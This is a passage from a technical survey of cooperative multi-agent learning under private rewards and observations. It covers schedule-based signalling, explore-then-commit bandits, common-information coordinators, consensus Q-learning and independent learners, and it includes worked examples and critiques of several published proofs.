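4. In the next round, player 1's highest index belongs to (2, 1) or (2, 2), and either way it plays arm 2. Player 2's highest index belongs to (1, 2) or (2, 2), and it also plays arm 2. The same happens in every later round.

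For a single learner, these growing margins would eventually correct an unlucky first sample. Here player 1 tries to play (2, 1) in every round, but it controls only half of the joint action. The team never plays either of the joint actions that the players disagree about, so the players never get the data that would resolve their disagreement.

With these averages, the players get stuck on (2, 2) in a quarter of all runs. In another quarter, the rankings are reversed and the players get stuck on (1, 1). Each round spent stuck adds 0.6 to the regret, so these runs alone bring the expected regret to about 30,000 after 100,000 rounds.

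This can happen even when one joint action is uniquely best. If the average reward of (1, 2) were 0.85 instead of 0.9, each player would rank the two good joint actions in the wrong order with probability 1/8, so the players would disagree and stay stuck in about 22% of runs.

### Signalling by leaving the schedule

Players who see one another's actions can use them as signals. Chang and Lu (2023), in *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication*, give an algorithm in which the players' tables differ but their list of candidate joint actions stays the same. Player $i$ keeps an interval around its own average for each joint action,

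$$\hat\mu^i_{\mathbf{a}} \pm \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\mathbf{a}}}}$$

where $n_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the number of times the team has played $\mathbf{a}$, $\delta$ is a small probability that depends on the planned number of rounds, and $\gamma$ scales the width. The players have equal counts, so their intervals have equal widths but different centres.

1. Before learning, the players agree on an order of all joint actions. Every joint action starts as a candidate, and the players try each one once.
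2. In each later round, the next candidate in the order is due. After the last one, they return to the first.
3. Each player checks whether its interval for some other joint action lies entirely above its interval for the one that is due.
4. If so, the player deliberately plays something other than its part of the joint action that is due. Otherwise it plays its part.
5. All players see the joint action that results. If it differs from the one that was due, they all remove the latter from the candidates. Each player then updates its interval for the joint action that the team actually played.

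Suppose the players are due to play (1, 1), but player 1's interval for (1, 1) lies below its interval for (2, 1). Player 1 therefore plays arm 2 instead of arm 1. Player 2 has no objection to (1, 1), so it plays arm 1. Both see that they played (2, 1), so they remove (1, 1) and move on to (1, 2).

The candidate list depends only on the agreed order and on actions that everyone sees, so it stays identical for all players by the same induction that kept the tables equal under a common reward. Each departure from the schedule removes one joint action from the list, so two robots with nine joint actions depart at most eight times.

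Ties also cause no problem. If "both left" and "both right" are equally good, their intervals keep overlapping as long as each interval contains its true average. Both joint actions remain candidates, and the robots alternate between them, earning 10 each time.

Chang and Lu prove regret of order $\log T$, the same growth as under a common reward. In their simulations of 100,000 rounds, this algorithm with private rewards had lower regret than mUCB with common rewards. They attribute this to its narrow intervals ($\gamma = 0.5$), which made the players explore less, and warn that intervals that are too narrow would remove good joint actions.

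Removals are permanent, so if the players wrongly drop the best joint action, they lose reward in every later round. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set the width of the intervals using the total number of rounds $T$, which the players must know in advance. If the players don't know $T$, they can play in blocks of doubling length and restart each block with a full candidate list, but this raises the regret to order $\log^2 T$.

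The width of the confidence intervals also determines how soon signals begin. Nguyen and colleagues simulated three players with four joint actions whose success rates were 0.05, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.04. With ordinary intervals of half-width $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$, separating even the worst action (0.03) from the best (0.08) takes about 37,000 plays of each, but in 100,000 rounds each joint action gets only about 25,000. The players therefore kept cycling through all four, and their regret grew almost linearly to about 3,000. With the tighter Kullback–Leibler intervals, regret levelled off near 700.

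Three players together hold three times as many samples as one, but the algorithm does not pool them. Each player can send one bit per round, by following or leaving the schedule, which is too little to share an average directly. The main term in the regret bound therefore does not shrink as the number of players grows.

### Signals in tasks with several states

Xu and colleagues extend the method to episodes with several steps. The agents keep a separate candidate list for each state, and the candidate they have played least often there is due next, with the shared order breaking ties. Each agent stores an upper and a lower value for every joint action and updates both with its own reward $r^i$:

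$$Q^{\text{up}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q^{\text{up}} + \alpha_t\,[\,r^i + V(s') + b_t\,]$$

$$Q^{\text{low}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q^{\text{low}} + \alpha_t\,[\,r^i + V(s') - b_t\,]$$

The learning rate and bonus are the same as in mQ-learning. An agent leaves the schedule when the upper value of the scheduled joint action is below the lower value of another joint action. The stated regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as for mQ-learning with common rewards.

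The proof of this result has a gap. It assumes that the true value lies between the upper and lower values, but both updates use the same optimistic estimate $V(s')$ of the next state. If the agents have rarely visited that state, the estimate may be far too high, which may make the lower value far too high as well. A joint action that leads there can then seem certain to beat a better one whose consequences the agents know well, and the agents permanently remove the better one. The problem does not arise in a bandit or in the last step of an episode, which has no next state. The natural fix would be to use a separate pessimistic estimate for the lower value, but the regret bound would then need a new proof.

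### Changing and continuous choices

Permanently removing a joint action makes sense only if the best one stays the same. In a contextual bandit, such as the later linear model of Chang and Lu, the features of each joint action change from round to round, and the best choice changes with them. With private rewards, each player estimates the feature weights from its own data and plays its part of the joint action with the highest index, without signalling to the others. The players agree whenever the best joint action is ahead by more than the difference between their estimates.

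The method needs the features to be random, so that near-ties are rare. After $t$ rounds, the players' estimates differ by about $1/\sqrt t$, so they disagree in roughly that share of rounds, and the total loss grows like $\sqrt T$. Chang and Lu state a bound of order $\sqrt T\log T$, but their proof drops the largest term in the width of the confidence set. With that term included, the bound on the chance of disagreement does not shrink. The proof therefore does not establish the rate, though it is plausible for players who keep learning.

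If an adversary picks the features, the players can lose in every round. Suppose (1, 1) and (2, 2) have almost the same high value and the other two joint actions are worth 0. With private noise, the players may prefer different ones, so they often mismatch and receive 0. An exact tie would avoid this problem. If (1, 1) and (2, 2) had identical features, each player would calculate equal values for them, whatever its estimates, and the shared order would settle the choice.

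Sometimes each player picks a number instead of an arm, so there are infinitely many joint actions. Chang and Karthik (2025), in *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Bandits in Metric Spaces*, assume that nearby joint actions have similar average rewards. The players can then agree on a grid and run the interval algorithm on its points. An adaptive version places finer points where rewards look better:

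- Each active point stands for a ball of joint actions around it, and the ball shrinks as the players collect more samples there.
- When part of the space is no longer inside any ball, the players halve the spacing of the grid until it has a point there. They activate the first such point in a shared order.
- A player leaves the schedule when another point is so much better that nothing inside the ball can be optimal. All players then remove the whole ball.

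For two players who each choose one number, the regret bound is of order $T^{5/6}$ with a fixed grid and $T^{3/4}$ with the adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. A continuous action can also carry more than one bit, since a player can encode its average in the action's exact position.

### When the agents share neither rewards nor actions

If the agents cannot see one another's actions, no agent notices when another departs from the schedule. They also cannot infer those actions from their own tables, because private rewards make the tables differ. They can still share a plan fixed in advance, which explore-then-commit algorithms use to collect data. Afterwards, each agent relies on its own estimates.

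The mDSEE algorithm of Chang and colleagues alternates between the two activities.

1. In exploration phase $\lambda$, the players go through all joint actions in an agreed order and play each one $K(\lambda)$ times, where $K$ is a slowly growing function. They know the schedule, so they know which joint action produced each reward.
2. Each player finds the joint action with the highest average in its own records.
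3. Each player plays its part of that joint action until the number of rounds reaches the next power of two. Then the next exploration phase begins.

Only rewards from exploration count towards the averages, because during commitment a player cannot be sure what the others are playing. The stated regret is of order $K(\log_2 T)\log T$, or $\log^2 T$ if $K(\lambda)=\lambda$.

Xu and colleagues' version for several states, mEXC, explores only once. For the first $K' = (SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ of $K$ episodes, the agents play the least-visited joint action in each state, which they agree on because their visit counts are equal. For the remaining episodes, each agent stops learning and acts greedily on its own table, breaking ties by the shared order. With $S = 10$ states, $A = 9$ joint actions and $K = 10^6$ episodes, exploration takes about 45,000 episodes.

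Each extra episode of exploration may lose reward, while the error in the final tables, which affects every later episode, falls only as $1/\sqrt{K'}$. The total loss is smallest when $K'$ grows as $K^{2/3}$, so the stated regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

### Does the commit step work?

According to the proof sketch for mEXC, all tables are close to the true values after exploration, so the agents choose the same greedy joint action. The sketch refers to the lockstep argument, but that requires exactly equal tables, because tables that are only close can have different best entries.

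The robots at the obstacle are a counterexample. "Both left" and "both right" are both worth 10, but each robot estimates them from its own noisy averages. Each robot is equally likely to rank either one first, independently of the other robot. The shared order for breaking ties doesn't help, because noise makes each robot's averages differ, leaving no tie to break.

| Robot 1 commits to | Robot 2 commits to | What they do | Value | Probability |
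|---|---|---|---|---|
| both left | both left | left, left | 10 | 1/4 |
| both left | both right | left, right | 0 | 1/4 |
| both right | both left | right, left | −10 | 1/4 |
| both right | both right | right, right | 10 | 1/4 |

The average is 2.5, the same as if the robots tossed separate coins. More exploration brings both averages closer to 10 but leaves the probability of a mismatch at one half.

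To compare this with the theorem, we can rescale the rewards so that 10 becomes 0.9 and −10 becomes 0.1, which leaves room for noise while keeping rewards between 0 and 1. The average loss during commitment is then 0.3 per attempt. Over a million attempts, the robots explore for about 21,000 and lose an average total of about 294,000 over the rest. If the number of attempts grows a thousandfold, this loss also grows a thousandfold, while a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ grows only a hundredfold. The game satisfies every assumption of the theorem, so the theorem is false as stated.

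A unique best joint action only partly solves the problem with mEXC. Suppose "both left" is better than "both right" by 0.01 on the rescaled values and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a run of a million attempts, the robots finish exploring and then commit to different joint actions about 40% of the time. In this game a longer run would fix that, but for a run of any length there is a game with a gap small enough to cause the same failure, so no bound of order $T^{2/3}$ can hold for all games at once.

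The sketch also assumes that exploration reaches every state often enough. Cycling through the joint actions, like exploring at random, can take billions of episodes to reach a state that only one particular sequence of choices leads to.

The result for mEXC therefore holds only under narrower conditions. In a fixed game where every state has a single best joint action and exploration reaches every state regularly, the agents' choices match once the errors fall below half the action gap. From then on, exploration accounts for most of the regret, and the $T^{2/3}$ growth holds. The number of episodes needed to reach this point depends on the gap.

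The 2021 theorem for mDSEE also requires a unique optimal joint action, although it does not state this. Its proof treats one joint action as optimal and concludes that the players choose it if every average has an error of less than half the smallest non-zero gap. If two joint actions are optimal, the players can choose different ones even when all the averages are that accurate. Later, Chang and Lu said that mDSEE requires a unique optimum, and Nguyen and colleagues said that with a tie the players mismatch with constant probability in every phase, so regret grows in proportion to time. Players using mDSEE at least choose again after each exploration phase, whereas a mismatch under mEXC lasts until the end of the run.

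The mDSEE theorem holds when the optimum is unique, but the players can take extremely long to identify it. Chang and colleagues call the bound gap-independent, although in the proof the required accuracy of the averages depends on the gap. With $K(\lambda)=\lambda$, each joint action has about 200 samples after a million rounds. If the gap between the best two joint actions is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a player needs about 21,000 samples of each to rank them correctly 98% of the time. That takes about 205 phases, and because the phases start at powers of two, the team needs about $2^{205}$ rounds. The fully private version in Chang and Karthik runs mDSEE on a grid, so it has the same weakness whenever two distant grid points are almost equally good.

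### Rounding with a shared random offset

Players can agree despite small differences in their estimates if they round them before acting. Parada, Zhao and Chang (2026) use rounding in *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, where players must choose the same grid without knowing how quickly rewards change between neighbouring joint actions. Each player estimates that rate from its own data, and different estimates would lead to different grids.

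Players who round their estimates to the nearest whole number can still disagree, however much data they collect. If the true value is 4.5, one may estimate 4.49 and the other 4.51, and the probability that they round to different numbers approaches one half. No fixed rounding boundaries avoid this problem in every game. The players therefore agree beforehand on a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, and each adds $U$ to its estimate and rounds down to a whole number. The chance that the true value lies close to a boundary then no longer depends on the game, and the probability of disagreement falls as $1/\sqrt E$, where $E$ is the number of samples per region.

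An exact tie causes the same problem, since the boundary then lies between "left is better" and "right is better". The same method would help the robots commit. Suppose each robot has plain averages from 2,300 samples, with a noise standard deviation of 2. Both robots round their averages to steps of 1 with a shared offset, then choose the first joint action on the shared list among those with the highest rounded value. They can disagree only if a rounding boundary falls between the lowest and highest of their four estimates for "both left" and "both right", which happens less than 9% of the time. With a hundred times as many samples, it happens less than 1% of the time. The drawback is that the robots may choose a joint action up to one step worse than the best, unless the step shrinks as data accumulate, like the tolerance in OAL.

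Parada and colleagues use the offset only to agree on the grid. Their players still run mDSEE to find the best joint action on it, so their regret bound for players who share neither rewards nor actions also requires a unique optimum.

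## How can agents that see different things keep a common estimate?

Like noisy rewards, differing perceptions can break the lockstep between agents. Buşoniu and colleagues warn that the team algorithms in their survey rely on exact measurements of the state. If perceptions differ at any point, the agents may update their Q-tables differently, and nothing then guarantees that their tables or policies match.

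Suppose the two robots meet two kinds of obstacle, crates and pillars, and keep separate entries for each. Every entry starts at 20, the learning rate is 0.5, the shared list begins with "both left", and the robots cannot see each other. Crates give the rewards from the original table. The robots meet a crate on each of their first two attempts, but robot 2's camera mistakes the first crate for a pillar.

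| Attempt | Robot 1 calculates | Robot 2 calculates | They play | Reward | Robot 1 changes | Robot 2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | left, left | left, left | 10 | crate, "left, left" to 15 | pillar, "left, left" to 15 |
| 2 | left, straight | left, left | left, left | 10 | crate, "left, straight" to 15 | crate, "left, left" to 15 |

On the second attempt, robot 1 moves on to the next joint action on the list, while robot 2 still has 20 in all its crate entries and starts at the top. Robot 1 goes left under either joint action, so the attempt succeeds, but robot 1 credits the reward of 10 to a collision. If they keep meeting crates, robot 2 stays one place behind on the list. After nine attempts, the one wrong reading has left robot 1's table with 15 for two joint actions that are really collisions and only 7.5 for "both right".

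Buşoniu and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange state measurements or parts of their Q-tables. In the simplest version, robot 1 sends its reading before every attempt and both robots use it. If the reading is wrong, both robots make the same mistake, so their tables stay equal. However, this requires a message at every step, and the team ignores whatever robot 2 sees.

### Calculating only from common information

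Agents can keep a common estimate if they calculate it only from common information, which is what every agent has observed and knows the others have observed. They can still use their private observations to choose actions. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator that has only the common information. The coordinator doesn't know what each agent sees privately, so it can't choose actions directly. Instead, it gives each agent a rule, called a prescription, that lists an action for every possible private observation. Each agent then takes the action listed for what it observed.

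Suppose crates and pillars are equally likely. "Both left" now gives a reward of 10 at a crate and 6 at a pillar, and "both right" gives 6 at a crate and 10 at a pillar. Every other joint action gives the same reward as in the original table. Robot 1 always recognises the obstacle, and robot 2 misidentifies it with probability $e$.

With two possible readings and three actions, each robot has $3^2 = 9$ possible rules, so the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs. Two of these matter here:

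- Both robots go left at a crate and right at a pillar. They earn 10 if robot 2 reads correctly. If it doesn't, they split up and earn 0 or −10, depending on the obstacle. The average is $10(1-e) - 5e = 10 - 15e$.
- Both robots go left whatever they see. The average is 8.

The first pair is better only if $e$ is below 2/15, or about 13%. Above that, the team does better if robot 1 ignores its own perfect reading, because robot 2 is too likely to act on a different reading.

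A coordinator that uses only common information can still produce any joint policy the agents could follow. Agent $i$'s policy is a function of the common information $c$ and the agent's private information $m_i$. Fixing $c$ leaves a function of $m_i$ alone, which is a prescription. Every set of individual policies therefore corresponds to a coordinator strategy, and vice versa.

Every agent can run its own copy of the coordinator, because the coordinator's inputs are common to all agents. If the agents also use the same formulas and tie-breaking rule, the lockstep proof applies, with the common information in place of the state. Each agent calculates the prescriptions for the whole team and applies its own prescription to its private observation.

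The method also shortens the search for a good policy. Nayyar and colleagues give an example with binary variables in which two agents see one common signal and each sees one private signal. An individual policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each agent has $2^4 = 16$ policies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal separately, comparing $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ pairs of prescriptions for each value, or 32 in all.

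In tasks with many steps, each agent has a current observation, a private memory and access to a shared memory. After acting, it sends part of its private data to the shared memory under a protocol the designer fixes in advance. If sharing is delayed by one step, for example, everyone knows all past observations and actions, and only each agent's current observation is private. Other researchers had already used variants of the approach for particular cases such as delayed and periodic sharing, according to *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013).

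The coordinator doesn't observe the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every combination of the state and the agents' private memories. It updates the belief from the last prescriptions and the new entries in the shared memory. All agents have this information, so their copies of the belief stay equal. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual model for a single decision-maker that cannot see the state, and Nayyar and colleagues solve it with standard POMDP methods.

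The difficulty is the number of prescriptions. If each of two robots has three actions and ten possible private observations, each has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible prescriptions, and the coordinator must choose from about 3.5 billion pairs at every step. Nayyar and colleagues also assume that the agents know the rewards and the probabilities of every transition and observation.

### Learning the prescriptions

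Arabneydi and Mahajan, in *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems with Partial History Sharing*, drop the assumption that the agents know the model. The agents then cannot calculate the belief, so the learner needs a substitute that depends only on common data. The general substitute is the list of all prescriptions and common observations so far. Each agent can keep this list without knowing any probabilities, and equal lists always lead to the same belief.

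The list grows without limit, so Arabneydi and Mahajan cap it at $N$ steps. When the learner would exceed the cap, it takes actions that return the system to a known state, which they assume is possible. This leaves an MDP with finitely many states, whose actions are the prescriptions. Q-learning or any other standard algorithm for finite MDPs can solve it.

Their test problem has two users who share a radio channel and can each hold one packet. At every step a new packet arrives for user 1 with probability 0.3 and for user 2 with probability 0.6. Each user sees only its own buffer, but both can tell who transmitted. If exactly one transmits, the packet gets through and the team earns a reward of 1. If both do, the packets collide and stay in the buffers. A prescription here is either "send if you have a packet" or "stay silent".

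If both users always send when they have a packet, the channel eventually jams, because once both buffers are full the users collide at every step. The learned schedule gives user 2 three turns for every turn of user 1. User 1 has a packet after a four-step wait with probability $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$. User 2 has one with probability 0.84 after a two-step wait and 0.6 after each one-step wait. The schedule therefore averages 0.700 packets per step, against 0.699 for a two-to-one ratio and 0.6 if user 2 always has the channel.

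The users must decide whose turn it is without using their private knowledge. Suppose it is user 2's turn and both users have packets. User 1 knows that it has a packet itself, but sees only a 0.6 probability that user 2 has one. If user 1 transmitted for that reason, the packets would collide.

The guarantee on the learned policy is loose. Its loss is at most

$$\frac{2\beta^N}{1-\beta}\,L_{\max}$$

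where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $L_{\max}$ the largest reward or cost in one step. In the channel example, $\beta = 0.99$, $N = 20$ and $L_{\max} = 1$, so the bound is about 164, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The bound falls below 1 only at about 530 steps. With the general list, even 20 steps would give more than $10^{17}$ states. The users in the example need only 42, because Arabneydi and Mahajan exploit the structure of the channel, where all that matters is how long each user has waited.

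The agents need a lot of common knowledge before they start. In a longer version, *Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing*, Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020) assume that all agents know every agent's possible actions and observations, which information they share, the discount factor and an upper bound on the cost of a step. The learning algorithm also needs the reward after each step, so the reward must be common knowledge too. In the channel example, both users can work it out from who transmitted.

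If every agent runs its own copy of the learner, the copies also need equal starting values and must explore in the same way. The shorter paper does not discuss this. Its theorem allows any learning algorithm that converges, including one that explores at random, in which case the copies would need a shared seed to stay equal, as with joint actions.

### Sending a message only when it pays

A common belief also lets an agent decide when a message is worth sending. The agent knows what its teammates will do if it stays silent, because their actions follow from the common information, so it can compare the team's expected reward with and without the message. Maayan Roth, Reid Simmons and Manuela Veloso proposed such a method in 2005.

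Suppose the obstacle has a gap on one side, and both robots believe with probability 0.7 that the gap is on the left. They earn 10 if both go through the gap and −10 otherwise. Only robot 1 has a camera, which identifies the side correctly 90% of the time. Without a message, the best plan from the common belief is for both to go left, which has an expected reward of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$.

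- If the camera shows the gap on the left, the message wouldn't change the plan, so robot 1 stays silent.
- If it shows the gap on the right, the probability that the gap is on the left falls to $0.07/0.34$, or about 21%. "Both left" is now worth −5.9 and "both right" 5.9. Going right alone would be worth −10. Robot 1 should send a message if it costs less than 11.8.

Robot 1 sends a message on 34% of attempts. If each message reduces the team's reward by 1, the average reward is 7.66, compared with 7 if robot 1 always reports what it sees and 4 if it never does. Robot 2 knows the rule, so when no message comes, it can infer that the camera showed the left side, and both robots raise their common estimate to 95%. This works only if messages always arrive. If one gets lost, robot 2 wrongly infers that the camera showed the left side, and the robots' estimates differ.

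### Exchanging estimates

Agents can also include private data in the calculation, let their tables differ, and exchange messages to bring the tables closer together. In *QD-Learning*, Kar, Moura and Poor (2012) consider agents that all see the state and the chosen action but receive private rewards, whose averages may differ between agents. The aim is to maximise the average reward over all agents. In one example, the agents are temperature sensors in a building, and a remote controller runs the heating.

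Each agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. Kar and colleagues write the algorithm in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, agent $i$ changes the entry for the current state and action as follows:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) - \beta_k \sum_{j} \big[Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_j(s,\mathbf{a})\big] + \alpha_k\big[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})\,\big]$$

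The sum runs over the agent's neighbours. The first change pulls the entry towards the neighbours' values, and the second is ordinary Q-learning with the agent's own reward. Both weights shrink as the number of visits $k$ to the entry grows.

Two robots had entries of 15.5 and 14 for "both left" after their sensors measured different rewards. Suppose both next measure 10, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.25. Robot 1's entry becomes $15.5 - 0.25 \times 1.5 + 0.25 \times (10 - 15.5) = 13.75$, and robot 2's becomes $14 + 0.25 \times 1.5 + 0.25 \times (10 - 14) = 13.375$. The difference falls from 1.5 to 0.375. Without the pull towards each other's entries, it would have fallen only to 1.125. The two pulls are equal and opposite, so they don't change the average of the two entries.

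### Why the pull must fade more slowly than the learning rate

The learning rate has to fade so that noise in the rewards averages out. If the pull fades just as fast, the agents never agree. This is easiest to see with two agents in a task that ends after one step. Subtracting one update from the other gives the difference $D$ between their entries:

$$D_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha - 2\beta)\,D + \alpha\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

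If the two agents' rewards differ by $\delta$ on average, the difference settles where the two terms balance:

$$D = \frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha + 2\beta} = \frac{\delta}{1 + 2\beta/\alpha}$$

Each new reward pushes the entries apart, and the pull brings them back together. How close they get depends on the ratio of the two weights, $\beta/\alpha$. Suppose "both left" gives robot 1 an average of 12 and robot 2 an average of 8, so that the team's average is 10. If $\beta$ always equals $\alpha$, the entries settle at 10.67 and 9.33, however long the robots practise. The difference disappears only if $\beta/\alpha$ grows without limit.

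In their simulation, Kar and colleagues let $\alpha$ shrink as $1/k$ and $\beta$ as $1/k^{0.2}$, so the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ grows as $k^{0.8}$. With equal constants, the formula gives a difference of 0.29 after 10 visits, 0.05 after 100 and 0.008 after 1,000.

Kar and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all the agents' tables converge to the same optimal table for the average reward, provided that the team keeps visiting every entry and the network is connected on average over time. Links may fail at random, and the network may even be disconnected at every moment. If the rewards can take extreme values, the pull $\beta$ must fade more slowly still. For example, if the rewards have little more than a finite variance and $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/k$, $\beta$ must shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{k}$.

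Kar and colleagues simulated 40 agents in a ring, where each exchanged values with its two neighbours and every link failed half the time. The agents' value tables reached agreement, and the agents learned nearly as fast as a central learner that received all the rewards. The task had only two states and two actions, and a remote controller picked the actions, so the agents never had to coordinate. Kar and colleagues leave the case where agents choose their own actions to future work.

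### Networked agents that choose their own actions

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, let each agent control its own action. Every agent sees the state and the joint action, but only its own reward. Their algorithms are of the actor-critic type, in which a learner keeps two sets of parameters. The critic estimates values, and the actor is the policy, which gives a probability for each action. In the first of their two algorithms, each agent repeats these steps:

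1. It draws an action from its own policy and observes the joint action, its reward and the next state.
2. It updates its critic, which estimates the value of joint actions for the whole team, using its own reward.
3. It calculates how much better the joint action was than the average over its own alternatives, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If it was better, the agent makes its own action more likely in that state, and otherwise less likely.
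4. It sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours and replaces its own with a weighted average of theirs and its own.

The agents average only their critics and keep their actors private, so no agent reveals its policy or reward function. The learning rates shrink over time but the averaging weights do not, so averaging again outweighs the agents' individual updates in the long run.

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for critics that are linear functions of known features. If the policies stay fixed, all critics converge to the parameters that a central learner with all the rewards would find. The actors learn more slowly than the critics, and their policies converge to a stable point. If the features describe the values well, that point is close to a local optimum. Like the equilibrium that independent learners reach, this optimum can be worse than another joint policy.

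Actor-critic agents settle ties differently. Suppose both sides of the obstacle are worth 10 and each robot goes left or right with equal probability. For robot 1, left is worth 5 on average and right is worth 0. For robot 2 it is the reverse. Robot 1 therefore shifts towards left and robot 2 towards right, and if they followed these averages exactly, they would end at the mixed equilibrium worth 3.3. But that equilibrium is unstable. Chance differences in the actions they draw push the robots off it, and each small shift towards one side makes that side more attractive to the other robot. After a period of collisions, they end up on the same side without an agreed list.

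In a simulation with 20 agents, two actions each and 20 states, a table covering every state and joint action would have needed about 21 million entries. Each agent's critic had ten parameters instead, so each message contained ten numbers. About 38 of the 190 possible links were active at any time. Both algorithms reached the same average return as central versions with access to every reward, and the critics converged to a common estimate long before the policies settled.

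Zhang and colleagues also tried small neural networks, for which they have no proof. Ten agents had to move to ten assigned landmarks without colliding, over 200 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Returns came close to those of the central versions, though learning was slightly slower. They suggest this is because information takes time to spread through the network of agents.

### What averaging buys and what it costs

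Unlike starting from identical values, averaging works even when rewards are private. It also removes differences in starting values much faster than learning alone. In the earlier example, learning took 458 sweeps through the table to shrink these differences a hundredfold. Ten agents in a ring can do the same in 34 rounds if, in each round, every agent replaces its table with an equal-weight average of its own and its two neighbours' tables.

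Each round of averaging multiplies the remaining disagreement by at most $\sigma_2$, a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for better-connected networks. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Finite-Time Convergence Rates of Decentralized Stochastic Approximation*, bound the error of a general class of averaging algorithms that includes a form of Q-learning. With a learning rate that shrinks as $1/k$, their bound on the squared error falls as $\log^2 k/k$, and its main term is proportional to $n/(1-\sigma_2^2)$ for $n$ agents. Starting values affect only a part of the bound that also shrinks to zero.

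| Network | Numbers sent per step, for one entry | Rounds for a hundredfold reduction | $n/(1-\sigma_2^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 20 | 34 | 42 |
| Ring of 40 | 80 | 559 | 2,447 |
| 40 agents, all linked | 1,560 | 1 | 40 |

Until the tables converge, the agents can disagree. Suppose the robots practise every joint action on a fixed schedule, with private normally distributed noise and an exact tie between "both left" and "both right". Without messages, their tables favour different sides half the time, however long they practise. With QD-learning's pull ($\alpha = 1/k$ and $\beta = 1/(3k^{0.2})$), this happens about 9% of the time after 100 visits to each entry and 1.4% after 10,000. The pull shrinks the difference between the tables faster than their shared error shrinks, so the shared error increasingly breaks the tie the same way for both robots. Robots in lockstep agree from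 the first attempt.

Averaging doesn't help the robot that mistook a crate for a pillar, because it updates the wrong entry and sends its neighbours a value for the wrong obstacle. Kar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that every agent sees the exact state. Common-information methods can handle private observations, but they need a common reward.

Agents with private rewards can keep their tables exactly equal by sending each other the rewards themselves. In a ring of 40 agents, a reward takes 20 steps to reach everyone if each agent passes on what it receives. If every agent waits 20 steps before updating its table with the team's average reward, they all have the same rewards and make the same update. This takes at least 1,560 transmitted numbers per step, compared with 80 for averaging between neighbours, and the tables stop being equal if a reward fails to reach even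 one agent. Averaging still converges when half the links fail.

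## What can be guaranteed when agents learn values only for their own actions?

Most of the methods so far estimate a value for every joint action, and the table of values soon becomes too large. With seven agents and six actions each, a joint-action learner stores $6^7 = 279{,}936$ values per state. An independent learner stores six, so the whole team stores 42. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives this example and adds that a robot learning joint-action values would have to recognise its teammates' actions through its own sensors, which is often difficult. Radio messages could replace the sensors, but links can be congested or lose data, as *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

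If an action that used to give a reward of 10 suddenly gives −10, an independent learner cannot tell whether a teammate has changed its policy, a teammate is exploring, or the reward is random. Its environment also changes whenever a teammate learns, so the convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning no longer applies.

### Two kinds of learner in small games

Claus and Boutilier tested both kinds of learner on a game with one state and two actions per agent. The team receives a reward of 10 if both agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the agents always choose at random, each action gives 5 on average, so an independent learner values both equally. The agents therefore used Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls over time, so choices start nearly random and become nearly greedy.

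The independent learners coordinated quickly. Over 100 trials, they settled on each of the two good joint actions about half the time. Early on, chance makes one action look slightly better, so both agents choose it more often, which makes it better still. The joint-action learners did only slightly better. They learn the value of each joint action but average these values using a forecast of their partner's behaviour, and the result is close to what an independent learner estimates directly.

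Agents can coordinate on a joint action that is not the best one. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, each agent has three actions. If both choose the first or both choose the third, they earn 10. If both choose the second, they earn 2. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty $k$, and every other combination gives 0. Against a partner that still acts at random, the average reward is $(10+k)/3$ for the first and third actions and $2/3$ for the second, so the second looks best whenever $k$ is below −8. With a penalty of −100, the agents almost always settle on the second action and earn 2.

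Their climbing game has a single best joint action, and learners still miss it.

| | Agent 2: first | Agent 2: second | Agent 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: second** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: third** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

While both agents act at random, the third action has the best average reward for each of them, so they begin with a reward of 5. Agent 2 then finds that its second action gives 6, and agent 1 switches to its own second action, which gives 7. From there, any change by one agent alone lowers the reward, so they stay at 7 and never reach 11.

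Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium in such one-state games, but give an informal argument instead of a full proof. The learning rate must decay in the usual way, every agent must keep trying every action, and exploration must fade. Exploration must also be random, so that the agents do not become "strictly correlated". For example, independent learners that start with identical tables, follow the same deterministic rule and receive the same rewards always choose the action with the same number. Two such agents never find a reward that requires them to choose different actions.

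For joint-action learners, Claus and Boutilier tried more optimistic exploration in the penalty game with $k=-10$. Agents that valued each action by its best possible match did poorly, because the game has two best joint actions and the agents had no way of knowing which to choose. Agents that also weighted this value by the probability that the partner would match it reached a reward of 10 every time. Claus and Boutilier conclude that little can be done for independent learners.

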